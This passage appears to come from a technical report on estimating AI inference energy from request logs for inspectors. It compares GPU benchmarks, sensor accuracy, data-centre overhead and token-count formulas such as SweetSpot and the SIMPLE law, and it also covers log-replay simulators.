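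When prefill and decode run on separate machines, the estimator can calibrate each group alone, because prefill energy depends mainly on new input tokens and decode energy on output tokens, context and batch size. But the two groups may also use different chips. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a DeepSeek-style model on Nvidia's H20, which has much less arithmetic capacity relative to its memory speed than an H100. With 64 requests per batch and 8,192 tokens of context, decode does about 11 FLOPs per byte read, so memory speed remains the limit and the H20's lower arithmetic capacity does not slow it. Prefill does about 1,000 FLOPs per byte and runs much more slowly on the H20. An operator might therefore buy H20s for decode alone, and a log that named one chip per model would then be wrong for one of the phases.

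The split also adds work that token counts don't include. After prefill, the KV cache must be sent to the decode machine, and in the running example it could be up to 8.9 gigabytes. Large mixture-of-experts models also exchange data between servers in every layer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that with 400-gigabit network links, this communication alone takes 14.76 milliseconds per output token, and the chips draw power while they wait.

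### Idle capacity

DeepSeek's service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average. The company moved spare servers to research and training at night. If it had kept all 278 on the service, about 18% of the server-hours would have been surplus, and the spare servers would still have drawn power.

With its GPUs idle at 150 watts and its CPUs, fans and other parts drawing roughly what they drew under light chat load, the Blackwell server would use about 700 watts, about half of the 1,375 watts it uses when saturated. It would use 0.92 joules per output token if it were always saturated, 1.4 joules if it were saturated half the time and idle for the rest, and 5.1 joules if it were saturated a tenth of the time and idle for the rest.

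The log would be the same in all three cases, except for its times. An estimator who knows which servers belong to the service can find the gaps between calls and count them at idle power. But the estimator also has to know whether the operator left the machines idle, switched them off or, like DeepSeek, gave them to jobs that this log doesn't record.

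## Measured energy per token and where the meter sits

Energy per token is the energy metered over a period, divided by the number of tokens the hardware handled in that period. A figure means little unless the reader knows where the meter was, which kind of token was counted and what period was chosen. Some sources invert the ratio and report tokens per second per watt, which is the same as tokens per joule.

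If seven requests like the one in the running example share an H100, the chip's ratings imply roughly 750 joules of GPU energy per call, about 590 for decode and 170 for prefill. The table gives the resulting joules per token if the rest of the server adds 70% to that, and the building's cooling and power distribution add 20% to the server's total.

| Where the energy is measured | Per output token (247) | Per processed token (5,247) | Per logged token (68,247) |
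|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, 750 J | 3.0 | 0.14 | 0.011 |
| Server, 1,275 J | 5.2 | 0.24 | 0.019 |
| Facility, 1,530 J | 6.2 | 0.29 | 0.022 |

All nine figures belong to the same call, yet the largest is more than 500 times the smallest.

Most published figures count only output tokens. For an agent, this attributes the energy used to prefill 5,000 tokens to the 247 tokens it wrote. The factor for converting one kind of figure into another depends on the workload. Energy per output token is 276 times energy per logged token for the coding call, but only 4.6 times for DeepSeek's service, where inputs were much shorter relative to outputs.

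### GPU benchmarks

ML.ENERGY, a project at the University of Michigan, measures GPU energy per output token on a busy server. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, describe the procedure. The benchmark sends a fixed set of requests to a vLLM server and waits until the batch reaches the largest size the configuration allows. It leaves out the start, when the batch is filling, and the end, when it is emptying, and measures the steady state between them:

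energy per output token = GPU energy in the steady state / output tokens generated in the steady state

Multiplying the energy per token by the average number of output tokens gives the average energy per response. The benchmark reads only the GPUs' built-in counters, because many data centers use the same GPU model but with different processors and memory. The paper also compares these measurements with the common shortcut of multiplying running time by the GPU's rated power. The shortcut nearly always overestimated the energy, by a factor of 4.1 for one small model on an H100. The 750 joules in the table come from this kind of calculation.

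*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 46 models and 7 tasks, including image and video generation, in 1,858 configurations on H100s and Nvidia's newer B200s. With each model in its most efficient configuration on B200s, the average answer to a graduate-level science question used 4,625 joules of GPU energy, and the average chat reply used 184. Most of this 25-fold difference is due to length, since the science answers averaged 6,988 output tokens and the chat replies 717.

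Qwen3 32B, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, shows where the rest comes from. On a single B200, it used 95 joules for a chat reply and 2,192 for a science answer, 23 times as much. The science answer was 11 times as long, and at the same batch size of 128, each of its output tokens used 1.5 times as much energy because longer responses have larger KV caches. Those caches also filled the GPU's memory, so the server could batch only 128 science requests, compared with 512 chat requests. The smaller batch raised the science answer's energy per token by another factor of 1.4.

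Within a single task, a larger batch cut GPU energy per output token three- to fivefold. Other settings lowered energy use in some configurations and raised it in others. Converting a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers raised its energy use by a median of 30% at batch sizes of 8 to 16 but lowered it by 11% at batch sizes of 65 to 256. With equal limits on the delay between tokens, the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons. The median saving across all 72 was 35%, but results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more.

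Adding GPUs at the same batch size usually increased energy use, but it could allow larger batches. One H100 could batch only 64 requests to GPT-OSS 120B, while two could batch 2,048, and the lowest energy per output token fell by 68%. An estimate based on the model and chip type, without the configuration, can therefore be off by a factor of several.

### Separating prefill from decode

*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues) measures prefill and decode energy separately. The tool samples the sensors of the GPUs, CPUs and memory, and of the whole server where possible, on one clock. It labels each sample with the phase the model was in and adds up the energy under each label. This works when all the requests in a batch prefill together and then decode together. With continuous batching, a single step can prefill one request while decoding others, and the labels can't divide that step's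 energy between the two phases.

The group tested the tool on servers with four H100s each. Energy per token for Llama 3 70B roughly tripled when prompts grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. The serving engines vLLM and TensorRT-LLM used about three times as much energy in prefill as two other engines, DeepSpeed and Transformers, but 25% to 40% less energy per token than Transformers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 used 7.3 times as much energy per token as the 1-billion-parameter one. The paper calls this faster than proportional growth, although the parameter count grew 70-fold.

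Its absolute figures for the largest models need care. For Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s, the paper reports between 163 and 236 joules per token in 16-bit arithmetic, depending on the load and on how the software split the model. It also reports about 45 kilojoules for a whole batch under the heaviest load. Dividing the batch energy by the energy per token gives about 200 tokens for a batch of 256 requests, less than one each, so the per-token figures probably don't count all the tokens the batch produced. Chung and colleagues got Qwen3 235B, a mixture-of-experts model, down to about 0.4 joules of GPU energy per output token. The Qwen model needs much less computation per token, but not enough less to explain a gap of roughly 400 times or more.

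### Provisioned and measured power

InferenceX, a benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, publishes energy per token calculated in two ways, and SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* warns that the two figures are not interchangeable. The provisioned figure divides a facility's power budget, including cooling and power delivery, by the measured token rate. The measured figure uses the accelerators' own readings during the run and covers only the chips.

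A power budget is the power a site must have available, and actual consumption can be much lower. On the Blackwell server that Luo and colleagues used for their agent tests, the power limits of the two GPUs and two CPUs add up to 1,860 watts. Under its heaviest chat load, the entire server, including fans, drew 1,375 watts. An inspector who compared metered energy with provisioned energy would therefore see a shortfall even if nothing was wrong.

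InferenceX withholds a measured figure when the readings behind it are invalid or it is unclear which hardware they cover. An inspector should do the same, because a failed sensor can otherwise look like an idle chip in the records.

### MLPerf Power

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the standard benchmark for AI hardware speed. *MLPerf Power* (2024) describes an extension that 20 organizations developed to measure power in systems from tiny sensors to data centers. The extension is in principle the best source of independently metered results, since it often uses external precision equipment. Niu and colleagues point out that such equipment is expensive and the benchmark mostly covers single servers and fairly small models.

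Few companies submit power measurements to MLPerf Inference. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) lists 27 submitters but only two sets of power results, from Lenovo for a data center system and from GATEOverflow for a small device outside the data center. MLCommons has since published v6.0, in April 2026, and v6.1, in September. For v6.1, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* highlights throughput, such as up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300 system for its successor, Vera Rubin. Dividing those throughputs by rated power would repeat the error that the ML.ENERGY measurements revealed.

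### From the GPU to the server

A GPU benchmark omits the rest of the machine. While the coding agent was working, the Blackwell server tested by Luo and colleagues drew 1,406 watts:

| Component | Power (W) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 | 55.9% |
| Two CPUs | 333 | 23.7% |
| Main memory | 14 | 1.0% |
| Everything else | 274 | 19.5% |

The last row includes an estimated 133 watts for fans and about 100 watts lost in converting the electricity to the voltages the chips need. The paper puts the GPUs' share of the server's energy at 55% to 59% across its agent, mathematics and chat tests, though its chat figures work out to nearly 60% at moderate load. For mathematics with extended thinking, the GPUs used 17.5 joules per output token and the whole server used 29.8.

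Multiplying a GPU figure by 1.7 or 1.8 to cover the whole server works only while the GPUs are busy. In the chat and agent tests, the rest of the server drew between 509 and 621 watts, however hard the GPUs were working. If the GPUs sat idle at 150 watts and the rest drew 550, the correct multiplier would be almost five. Estimates would be more accurate if they added a fixed wattage for the rest of the server whenever it is on.

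*Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) shows that GPU energy alone can be a poor predictor of whole-system energy. Simple regressions based on GPU readings, fitted for 12 models, had average errors ranging from 28.5% for Llama 70B to 44.2% for Mistral 8B. The paper attributes the error to interactions between computation, synchronization and the rest of the system when software splits a model over several GPUs.

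The fixed number of watts also has to come from the right server. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated laboratory meter to the power supplies of a server with four H100s and subtracted the power readings for the GPUs, CPUs and memory. With the server idle, 783 watts remained, nearly three times the "everything else" of the Blackwell server. During a stress test of the CPUs and memory, 941 watts remained, so the remainder isn't quite constant.

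The group also checked Code Carbon, a widely used program that estimates a computer's energy use from its internal counters. Its largest error was 10.3%. Measuring the unreported power in advance reduced that to 8.9%, and estimating the expected load beforehand reduced it to 6.6%. Those are good results for a method that takes little effort, but they come from training runs on a single, thoroughly measured machine.

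### From the server to the building

The usual measure of a data center's overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Kocher and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.58 for 2020, while Google reports about 1.09 for its data centers. The 29.8 joules per output token from the mathematics test would become 32.5 at Google's PUE and 47.1 at the 2020 average.

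The choice of PUE alone therefore changes a facility-level prediction by 45%. An annual average isn't good enough for a single-day reconciliation, because cooling needs depend on the weather, and a half-empty building spreads its fixed overhead over fewer machines. With one meter at the facility's supply and others on the lines to the server rooms, an inspector could measure PUE for the same hours as the log.

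### What operators have disclosed

Google measured the energy its Gemini apps used in production and published the results in August 2025 in *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues). The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. The AI chips that processed it used 0.14 watt-hours, and the CPUs and memory in their servers used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for surges in demand accounted for 0.02, and data center overhead for another 0.02. The total was 1.7 times what the active AI chips used.

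Unlike most benchmarks, an inspector's meter always includes the energy used by idle machines. Chung and colleagues call the scope of Google's figure the most comprehensive available, but note that the figure comes from internal systems and may not apply elsewhere.

Google's figure is also hard to use for estimating the energy behind a log. It is energy per prompt, and Google didn't publish the number of tokens in the median prompt or its reply. The figure is also a median, while estimating a total requires the mean, which can be much higher if a small share of prompts is very long. And a chat prompt is a poor guide to an agent session with dozens of calls.

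OpenAI has disclosed much less. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't say which equipment or queries this covered. The two companies' figures could differ because of the models, the equipment counted, or one being a median and the other an average.

### The accuracy of on-chip sensors

Nearly all the benchmark figures above depend on sensors built into the hardware. External meters are more accurate, but as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes, they need dedicated equipment and are hard to install throughout a large cluster.

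Most recent Nvidia GPUs measure current by passing it through a small resistor of known value and reading the voltage across it. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested this system on more than 70 GPUs. They had physical access to about 20 of them, where they could also insert their own meter between the power supply and the card. Nvidia documented an accuracy of within 5 watts, but the error was usually proportional to the power, up to about 5% either way. On a GPU drawing 700 watts, that is an error of up to about 35 watts.

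Each card's error was very consistent, so a single comparison with an external meter can correct that card's later readings. But the errors differed from card to card, even within a model, and followed no pattern by model or manufacturer. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel in a big cluster, so an error of 5% per card would shrink to about 1.8% for the total of eight cards and to less than 0.2% for a thousand. Yang and colleagues caution that this cancellation isn't guaranteed, and an error common to a whole production batch would remain.

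Timing causes a separate error. Nvidia's power readings update only about ten times a second. On the A100, each reading averages only the last 25 milliseconds, leaving three-quarters of the running time unmeasured. The H100's instantaneous power reading works the same way, but its default reading is an average over one second. When the Oxford group ran a load that rose and fell every 100 milliseconds on an A100, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Inserting 25-millisecond pauses, so that the sensor sampled different parts of the cycle, reduced the standard deviation to below 5%.

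This probably matters less for a busy language-model server, where a decode step can take under 10 milliseconds and one reading spans several steps. Short measurements are riskier, so *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) subtracts the GPU's cumulative energy counter reading at the start of a run from the reading at the end, and uses power samples only as a check.

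The software that collects the readings can introduce more error than the sensor. Kocher and colleagues trained 500 image-recognition networks on one H100 and compared software energy readings with their external meter. For single passes through the training data, readings from nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool, had a correlation of only 0.64 with the meter, because in 39% of the passes the tool returned no more than ten samples in about 12 seconds. Over complete training runs the correlation was 0.99. Reading the underlying library directly gave 0.99 even for single passes. A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant error, since a sensor that always reads 5% low would still correlate perfectly.

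Sensors can also differ in what they cover, so "energy at the GPU" can mean the energy used by the chip or by the entire card. The Energy-Efficient Systems and AI Lab (ESAIL) at Heidelberg University compared an AMD consumer GPU's own readings with those from a meter on its supply lines. The two energy figures differed by 11.7% on one training job and 15.9% on another, with the GPU's own reading the lower one. ESAIL attributes the gap to losses in the card's voltage regulators, which the GPU's sensor didn't measure.

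CPU readings have similar problems. On the Blackwell server, Intel's built-in energy counters agreed with the server's separate power sensors to within 0.6%, but Luo and colleagues had no external meter to check either of them. Huo (2026) reports in *Tooling More Tools*, a presentation at Polytechnique Montréal, that Intel's counters read too low by an amount that varies with the processor generation and the instructions being executed. A correction measured on one server may therefore be wrong for another, or for different software on the same server.

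### Differences between identical chips

Two GPUs of the same model may also do the same work at different speeds or power levels, because chips vary in manufacture and some run hotter than others. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) measured this on five large US computing clusters. Within a cluster of nominally identical GPUs, performance varied by 8% on average and by as much as 22%, and the slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. When GPUs run at the same power limit, one that is 8% slower uses about 8% more energy for the same tokens.

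Those GPUs were older than the H100, and the only language model tested was BERT, which is far smaller than today's models and doesn't generate text token by token, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Built-in sensors can't easily show how much newer chips vary, because if one H100 reports 4% more power than its neighbor on the same job, the cause could be the chip or the resistor that measures its power. Like sensor errors, random differences between chips average out in a large cluster, but a calibration run on one or two cards could be off by several percent for the rest.

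### What the benchmarks leave out

The first difference between the benchmarks and agent traffic is context length. ML.ENERGY's text tasks are chat, science questions and code completion, and TokenPowerBench stops at prompts of about 10,000 tokens, while the call in the running example has 68,000, mostly cached. Measurements with short prompts miss most of the KV-cache traffic of such a call, and measurements with long prompts but no caching include energy for prefill that caching avoids.

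Newer benchmarks are starting to cover this gap. SemiAnalysis added a test called AgentX to InferenceX, using recorded agent sessions with cache hit rates above 95%. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* lists the test's measures, which include whether repeated text is read from GPU memory, read from main memory or recomputed.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reports how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt of measured power while meeting minimum speeds. An inspector could invert that number to get watts per agent, then multiply by the agent-hours in a log to estimate energy. For example, a system that served 2,000 agents per megawatt would use 500 watt-hours per agent-hour. The inspector would need to know only how many agents were running at any time, but the estimate assumes they were as active as those in the benchmark.

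The second omission is partial load. ML.ENERGY deliberately measures a full server, which makes its results repeatable but gives close to the minimum energy per token for each configuration. Real services have quiet hours, so a prediction based on a steady-state benchmark will tend to be too low, and an inspector might mistake the extra energy for hidden work.

The benchmarks also run one model at a time, usually on hardware reserved for it. An AI lab may instead run several models on one cluster, move GPUs between them during the day and fill spare capacity with training. Finally, ML.ENERGY and TokenPowerBench measure only models with public weights, so joules per token for a leading commercial model must come from its developer or be estimated from open models that may not be similar to it.

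### Which figures carry over to another site

Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) notes that the same AI cluster may deliver very different amounts of output depending on its configuration and use. An inspector should therefore be most wary of borrowing averages such as joules per token or per prompt, because they depend on one operator's mix of models, prompts and load. The industry's average PUE isn't transferable either.

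A GPU measurement can apply to another site if both use the same model, number format, chip and serving engine, and if the batch size, context length and power limit are similar. Even then, it soon goes out of date. NVIDIA reports that software improvements alone raised performance to as much as 1.6 times its earlier level between v6.0 and v6.1 of MLPerf Inference, within about five months. If power stayed the same, energy per token would have fallen by up to 38%.

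A measurement of a server's non-GPU power also applies to other servers of the same model with the same parts and cooling, but not to servers that only have the same GPUs. Sensor corrections apply only to the card they were measured on. The methods can all be reused on other servers, including metering at the power supplies, subtracting the reported GPU power, and using energy counters instead of power samples.

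Rated power also sets an upper limit on energy use. Apart from brief spikes, an H100 limited to 700 watts can't use much more than 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour, whatever it is running, so 1,000 of them should use at most about 16,800 kilowatt-hours a day. If the meter at a site with 1,000 such chips shows far more than that, after allowing for the rest of the servers and the building, the site probably has equipment that the inspector doesn't know about. The inspector doesn't need a token count for this check.

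## Formulas that predict energy from token counts

A joules-per-token figure holds only for the workload it was measured on, but a log contains calls of very different lengths. Several research groups have therefore published formulas that estimate a call's energy from its token counts. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues compare nine of them, including their own, and sort them by mathematical form, which determines which parts of the hardware's work a formula can represent. Below, *I* is the number of input tokens in a call, *O* is the number of output tokens, and *a* to *g* are coefficients that researchers fit to their measurements.

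### Token counts and their product

The simplest form is linear:

energy = *a* + *b* × *I* + *c* × *O*

Under this formula, every token uses a fixed amount of energy, just as most providers charge a fixed price per token. The estimate requires only the number of calls and the two token totals. But the energy per output token grows with context length, so no single value of *c* fits both short and long contexts. For each output token, a chip running Llama 3.1 8B reads 0.13 gigabytes of KV cache at 1,000 tokens of context and 8.9 gigabytes at 68,000.

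Other formulas add a product:

energy = *a* + *b* × *I* + *c* × *O* + *e* × *I* × *O*

The model reads the cache entries of all *I* input tokens to generate each of the *O* output tokens. The product *I* × *O* counts those reads but omits the reads of the model's own earlier output, which number about *O*²/2. For the running example, the product is 16.8 million and the omitted part is about 30,000, so the omission hardly matters. But if a reasoning model answers a 500-token question with 7,000 tokens, the product is 3.5 million and the omitted part is 24.5 million.

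A formula that multiplies input tokens by output tokens needs the counts for each call, not just the totals. Suppose one call has 100,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, and another has 2,000 and 1,000. The products add up to 7 million. An estimator who had only the totals, and used the average input and output counts for both calls, would get about 54 million.

### Server power and speed

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, start with the server:

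energy = PUE × server power × output tokens / output tokens per second

The group, all from Microsoft, took the speeds from published benchmarks and fitted a regression of the logarithm of speed on the logarithms of *I* and *O*. Energy then varies with each token count raised to a fixed power, so Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues call this a power-law formula. The group assumed that server power averages about 70% of the maximum (10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s) and usually lies between 40% and 90%. They drew 10,000 random combinations of power, PUE and output length. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median query used 0.31 watt-hours, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60. When the median output was 5,000 tokens, the median query used 3.91 watt-hours.

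Most measurements from production-like systems fall within the middle half of the group's estimates for the same model. This is a loose test, because that middle half spans a nearly fourfold range and the group converted several measurements to a common chip and number format before comparing them. Most of the measurements also cover only the GPUs' energy, while the estimates include the rest of the server and the building.

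The speeds are uncertain too. For Llama 3.1 405B with 500 input and 2,000 output tokens, one of the group's sources gives 3,662 tokens per second on eight H100s and another gives 2,050. The choice between them changes the predicted energy by a factor of 1.8. The published table has only three speeds for DeepSeek-R1, and the regression has three coefficients, so a good fit for that model means little.

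The main analysis also fixes the input at 500 tokens. In the same benchmarks, raising it to 20,000 cuts the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 3,662 to 370 tokens per second. Oviedo and colleagues warn that prefill would use substantially more energy at 100,000 input tokens, and that tool calls may account for most of the energy agents use. An inspector could still use the formula with speeds and power from the site, since energy equals power multiplied by time for any workload.

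### Quadratic formulas

Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SweetSpot*, derived their formula from the FLOPs and memory operations of prefill and decode. They gave every combination of *I* and *O* that appeared its own coefficient:

energy = *a* + *b* × *I* + *c* × *O* + *e* × *I* × *O* + *f* × *I*² + *g* × *O*²

The *I*² term covers the comparisons between input tokens in prefill, and the *O*² term covers the cache that grows as the model writes.

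The group tested the formula on 13 dense models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each on a single H100 running Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM engine. Input and output lengths each took seven values from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and the engine processed 1,000 identical requests for each of the 49 combinations. With the six coefficients fitted separately for each model, the predictions differed from the measured energy per output token by an average of 1.79%, compared with 31.4% for the input-times-output formula.

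For every model, the least efficient combination of input and output lengths was the longest input with the shortest output. The most efficient combination produced on average 33 times as many output tokens per joule. Agent calls typically have long inputs and short outputs, so they resemble the least efficient case.

The formula has no term for batch size, and the tests all used the same limit of 1,024 requests per batch. Lowering the limit to 64 reduced the best result for Llama 3.2 1B from 120.7 to 48.9 output tokens per joule. Sending Falcon-RW 7B only 10 requests instead of 1,000 reduced its best result from 18.8 to 2.25. A formula with an error of 1.8% at one load can therefore be wrong by a factor of 2.5 to 8 at another.

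### Energy per FLOP and per bit

Another approach attaches a physical cost to each operation. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* uses 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP and 11.68 picojoules per bit moved to or from an H100's high-bandwidth memory. For the older A100 the figures are 0.70 and 13.11. All four come from earlier measurements of the chips:

energy = 0.52 pJ × FLOPs + 11.68 pJ × bits moved × a correction for inefficient memory use

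In the running example, the two coefficients give about 130 joules for the cached request's computation of about 0.25 PFLOP. If seven such requests share the chip, each one's share of the memory traffic is about 2.8 terabytes, which adds about 260 joules. The total of 390 joules is about half of the 750 that the chip's ratings imply. The true figure is probably between the two, because estimates from rated power are usually too high and the coefficients leave out the power a chip draws regardless of how many operations it performs.

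Unlike this calculation, the paper's own estimator uses the training figure of 6 FLOPs per parameter and adjusts the memory traffic with several fitted factors. One factor is the share of the weights that the chip reads from memory during a whole request, which is 4% for a model with 8 billion parameters. A dense model needs all its weights at every step, so 4% would be enough for a request with 500 output tokens only if about 12,000 requests shared each step. The extra FLOPs and the missing memory traffic partly cancel out.

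The paper reports errors of 5% to 27% for four model sizes, but it tests the estimator against the same study whose measurements it used to set the factors. The estimator gives the same energy for the 70 and 72 billion parameter models, although the larger one used 30% more in the measurements. Any formula that gives both models the same energy must be at least 13% wrong for one of them.

Fitted coefficients can also seem to describe the hardware more directly than they do. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted one energy per FLOP and one per memory operation to the H100 data, got 1.86 and 4.3 picojoules, and called both consistent with hardware measurements. But they count each 16-bit number as one memory operation, so the second figure is only 0.27 picojoules per bit, about one-fortieth of the measured value. Their count presumably includes many numbers that never leave the chip.

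### The SIMPLE law

A SweetSpot fit requires measurements of every model, because the coefficients absorb the model's architecture. The same Bologna group wrote the architecture into a second formula, the SIMPLE law, whose four coefficients are the same for all models:

energy = θ₁ × *d*² × *L* × *I* + θ₂ × *d* × *L* × *R* × (*I* × *O* + *O*²/2) + (θ₀ + θ₃ × *d* × *L*) × *O*

As before, *d* is the hidden size, *L* the number of layers and *R* the number of key-value heads per query head. The result is GPU energy in joules, with

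θ₀ = −1.866 × 10⁻³, θ₁ = 3.308 × 10⁻¹¹, θ₂ = 1.041 × 10⁻⁹, θ₃ = 2.020 × 10⁻⁷.

The three terms cover different work:

- **Prefill.** The number of weights grows roughly with *d*² × *L*, so this term is the cost of multiplying each input token by the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B it is 0.0178 joules per input token.
- **KV cache.** The cache entry for one token grows with *d* × *L* × *R*, and the part in brackets counts how often the chip reads such an entry. For Llama 3.1 8B the term implies 0.26 joules per gigabyte read, close to the 0.21 that follows from the H100's ratings.
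- **Next token.** This is the remaining cost of each output token, whatever the context. For Llama 3.1 8B it is 0.025 joules.

The group derived this formula from the full operation counts by removing terms with little statistical weight, dropping lower-order terms and trying different ways of grouping the rest. A version with 25 coefficients was slightly less accurate on models that weren't used to fit it.

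### What the error figures measure

The group compared the formulas by refitting them to the same data from the SweetSpot tests, which covered 13 models and 49 length combinations. Each error is the average percentage by which a formula's predictions missed the measured energy per output token.

| Form of the formula | Error when fitted to each model separately | Error on a model left out of the fit |
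|---|---|---|
| Linear | 38% | 45%, with parameter count added |
| Input times output | 20% | – |
| Power law | 63% | – |
| Quadratic (SweetSpot) | 1.8% | 69% |
| Energy per FLOP and per bit | – | 38% |
| SIMPLE | 12%, with one fit for all models | 13% |

The middle column shows how closely each formula fits the measurements used to set its coefficients. SweetSpot's 1.8% means that its curve has the right shape for this chip, engine and load, but it doesn't show how well the formula would predict the energy use of a model that nobody has measured.

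For the last column, the researchers removed all 49 measurements of one model, fitted the formula to the other 12 models, predicted the missing measurements, and repeated this for each model. SweetSpot's error rises to 69% because the formula doesn't account for model size, while SIMPLE's barely changes. In a third test, *k*-fold cross-validation, they removed a random tenth of all the measurements at a time, so the fit still included every model but not every combination of lengths. SIMPLE's error was also 12% in that test.

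The error on a model left out of the fit is the most relevant figure for an inspector who can't run the model, but the test was easier than a real inspection. When Llama 3.1 8B was left out, for instance, the fit still included two smaller Llama models. All the models were dense, with at most 9 billion parameters. No test changed the chip, the engine or the batch limit, or mixed requests of different lengths.

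The choice of fitting method also affects the errors. On the same measurements, the input-times-output formula has an error of 20% in this comparison and 31% in the SweetSpot paper. In the later comparison, the researchers weighted the measurements to keep the largest energies from dominating the fit. The power-law row is probably unfair to Oviedo and colleagues. They designed their speed regression for calls in which decode dominates, but many of the 49 combinations have long inputs and short outputs.

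### The law applied to an agent's call

The group then applied the SIMPLE law to the median request from GitHub Copilot, the basis of the running example. With 68,000 input tokens, 247 output tokens and no caching, Llama 3.1 8B would use 1,788 joules. With 63,000 tokens cached, prefill energy falls from 1,208 joules to 89 and the total to 669. A request with 5,000 input tokens and the same output would use 138 joules, so the Copilot request would use 13 times as much energy without caching and 4.8 times as much with it.

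The paper calls the 138-joule request non-agentic, but the request's input is about five times as long as a median chat prompt. The law predicts that an ordinary chat request with 1,000 input and 100 output tokens would use about 24 joules, so the cached agent request would use 28 times as much.

These figures apply the law outside its test range, since 68,000 input tokens is almost 17 times the longest input in the data. The KV-cache term probably extrapolates better than the prefill and next-token terms, because its implied energy per gigabyte is close to the physical figure.

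The prefill term is proportional to the number of input tokens and ignores the comparisons between them. At 4,096 tokens, those comparisons add about 8% to the FLOPs of prefill. At 68,000, they take more FLOPs than multiplying by the weights does. If energy is proportional to FLOPs, uncached prefill would take about 2,700 joules instead of 1,208, and prefill in the cached request would take about 300 joules instead of 89, because the new tokens are also compared with the cached ones.

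The next-token term reflects the large batches in the tests. Reading the weights of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 3.4 joules, so 0.025 joules per output token is possible only if well over 100 requests share each reading. If only seven requests share it, as with the agent's long contexts on an H100, reading the weights adds about 120 joules to the call, while the law predicts 6 joules for all next-token work.

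Together, the two corrections raise the formula's prediction for the agent's cached request by about half, from 669 joules to about 1,000, although the formula's error on its own data is 12%. The corrections are rough, and no one has published a measurement of this exact call to test them against.

### Replaying the log in a simulator

Batch size is missing from all these formulas because they treat each call separately. A serving simulator recovers it by working through the calls together:

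1. It reads each request's arrival time, input length and output length from the log.
2. It applies the engine's scheduling rules to decide which requests share each step.
3. It predicts how long each step takes, given the requests in it.
4. It assigns a power level to each step and to the idle gaps between steps.
5. It adds up power multiplied by time, which gives both the total energy and a curve of power over the day.

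Requests that overlap in the log share the weights in the simulation, as they did on the chip. A power curve is also easier to compare with meter readings than a single daily total is.

*Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) tests this approach almost as an inspector would use it. The researchers ran three copies of Llama 3.1 8B with vLLM on A100s and sent them news articles in more than 40,000 requests, at 19 rates from 2 to 50 requests per second (7% to 181% of the system's capacity). They then replayed each run in the simulator with the logged arrival times and actual token counts. The simulated GPU energy was within 2.5% of the measured energy at every rate.

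The simulator predicted delays less accurately than energy. Its average error for the wait before the first output token was 9.1%, rising to 28.5% when the system was close to saturation. The difference probably arises because a request that waits a little longer still needs the same computation.

*LLMServingSim 2.0* (2026) covers more of the system, dividing power among seven components, including accelerators, CPUs and memory. Its estimates of total energy differed from measurements on a system with Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs by an average of 1.34%. It can also simulate prefix caching, mixture-of-experts models and separate machines for prefill and decode, all of which an agent service may use.

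Errors of 1% to 3% are much lower than SIMPLE's 12%, but they come from systems that the researchers had already studied. In the test with news articles, the researchers had calibrated the simulator's models of individual steps on the same version of vLLM. The articles were also far shorter than an agent's context, and the simulator's input included every request on the chips. If an agent's calls share a server with other customers' requests, a simulation based on the agent's log alone will underestimate the batch sizes and overestimate the energy per call.

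Inspectors could use the procedure in *TokenPowerSandbox* (2026). Its software saves the predictions, the configuration and the order of the workload before any measurement, and it rejects the comparison if the predictions don't come first. An estimator therefore can't adjust a batch size or a hit rate afterwards to make the prediction match the meter reading. The software also won't apply a fitted correction to a different model, engine, number of GPUs or output length.

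### Which method suits which log

These formulas can't be used on a level 1 log, which has no token counts. For such a log, the typical energy per call should come from measurements of the same agents, because Oviedo and colleagues' figure of 0.31 watt-hours is for short chat queries.

When a log records input and output tokens for each call (level 2), the input-times-output formula is a reasonable choice for agents, because their contexts are usually much longer than their answers. Its coefficients must come from a similar model. At this level, missing cache counts matter more than the choice between formulas. Under the SIMPLE law, 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens use 669 joules with caching and 1,788 joules without.

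A level 3 log identifies the model and counts the cached tokens. If the inspector knows the model's dimensions but can't run it, SIMPLE with the corrections for long contexts is the best published formula, at least for a dense model. If the inspector can run the model on the same hardware, a calibration run can supply coefficients for a quadratic formula like SweetSpot's. The run should use contexts as long as the agents', include cached text, and measure at several batch sizes. The formula would also need a term that SweetSpot's lacks, the number of new input tokens multiplied by the number of cached ones.

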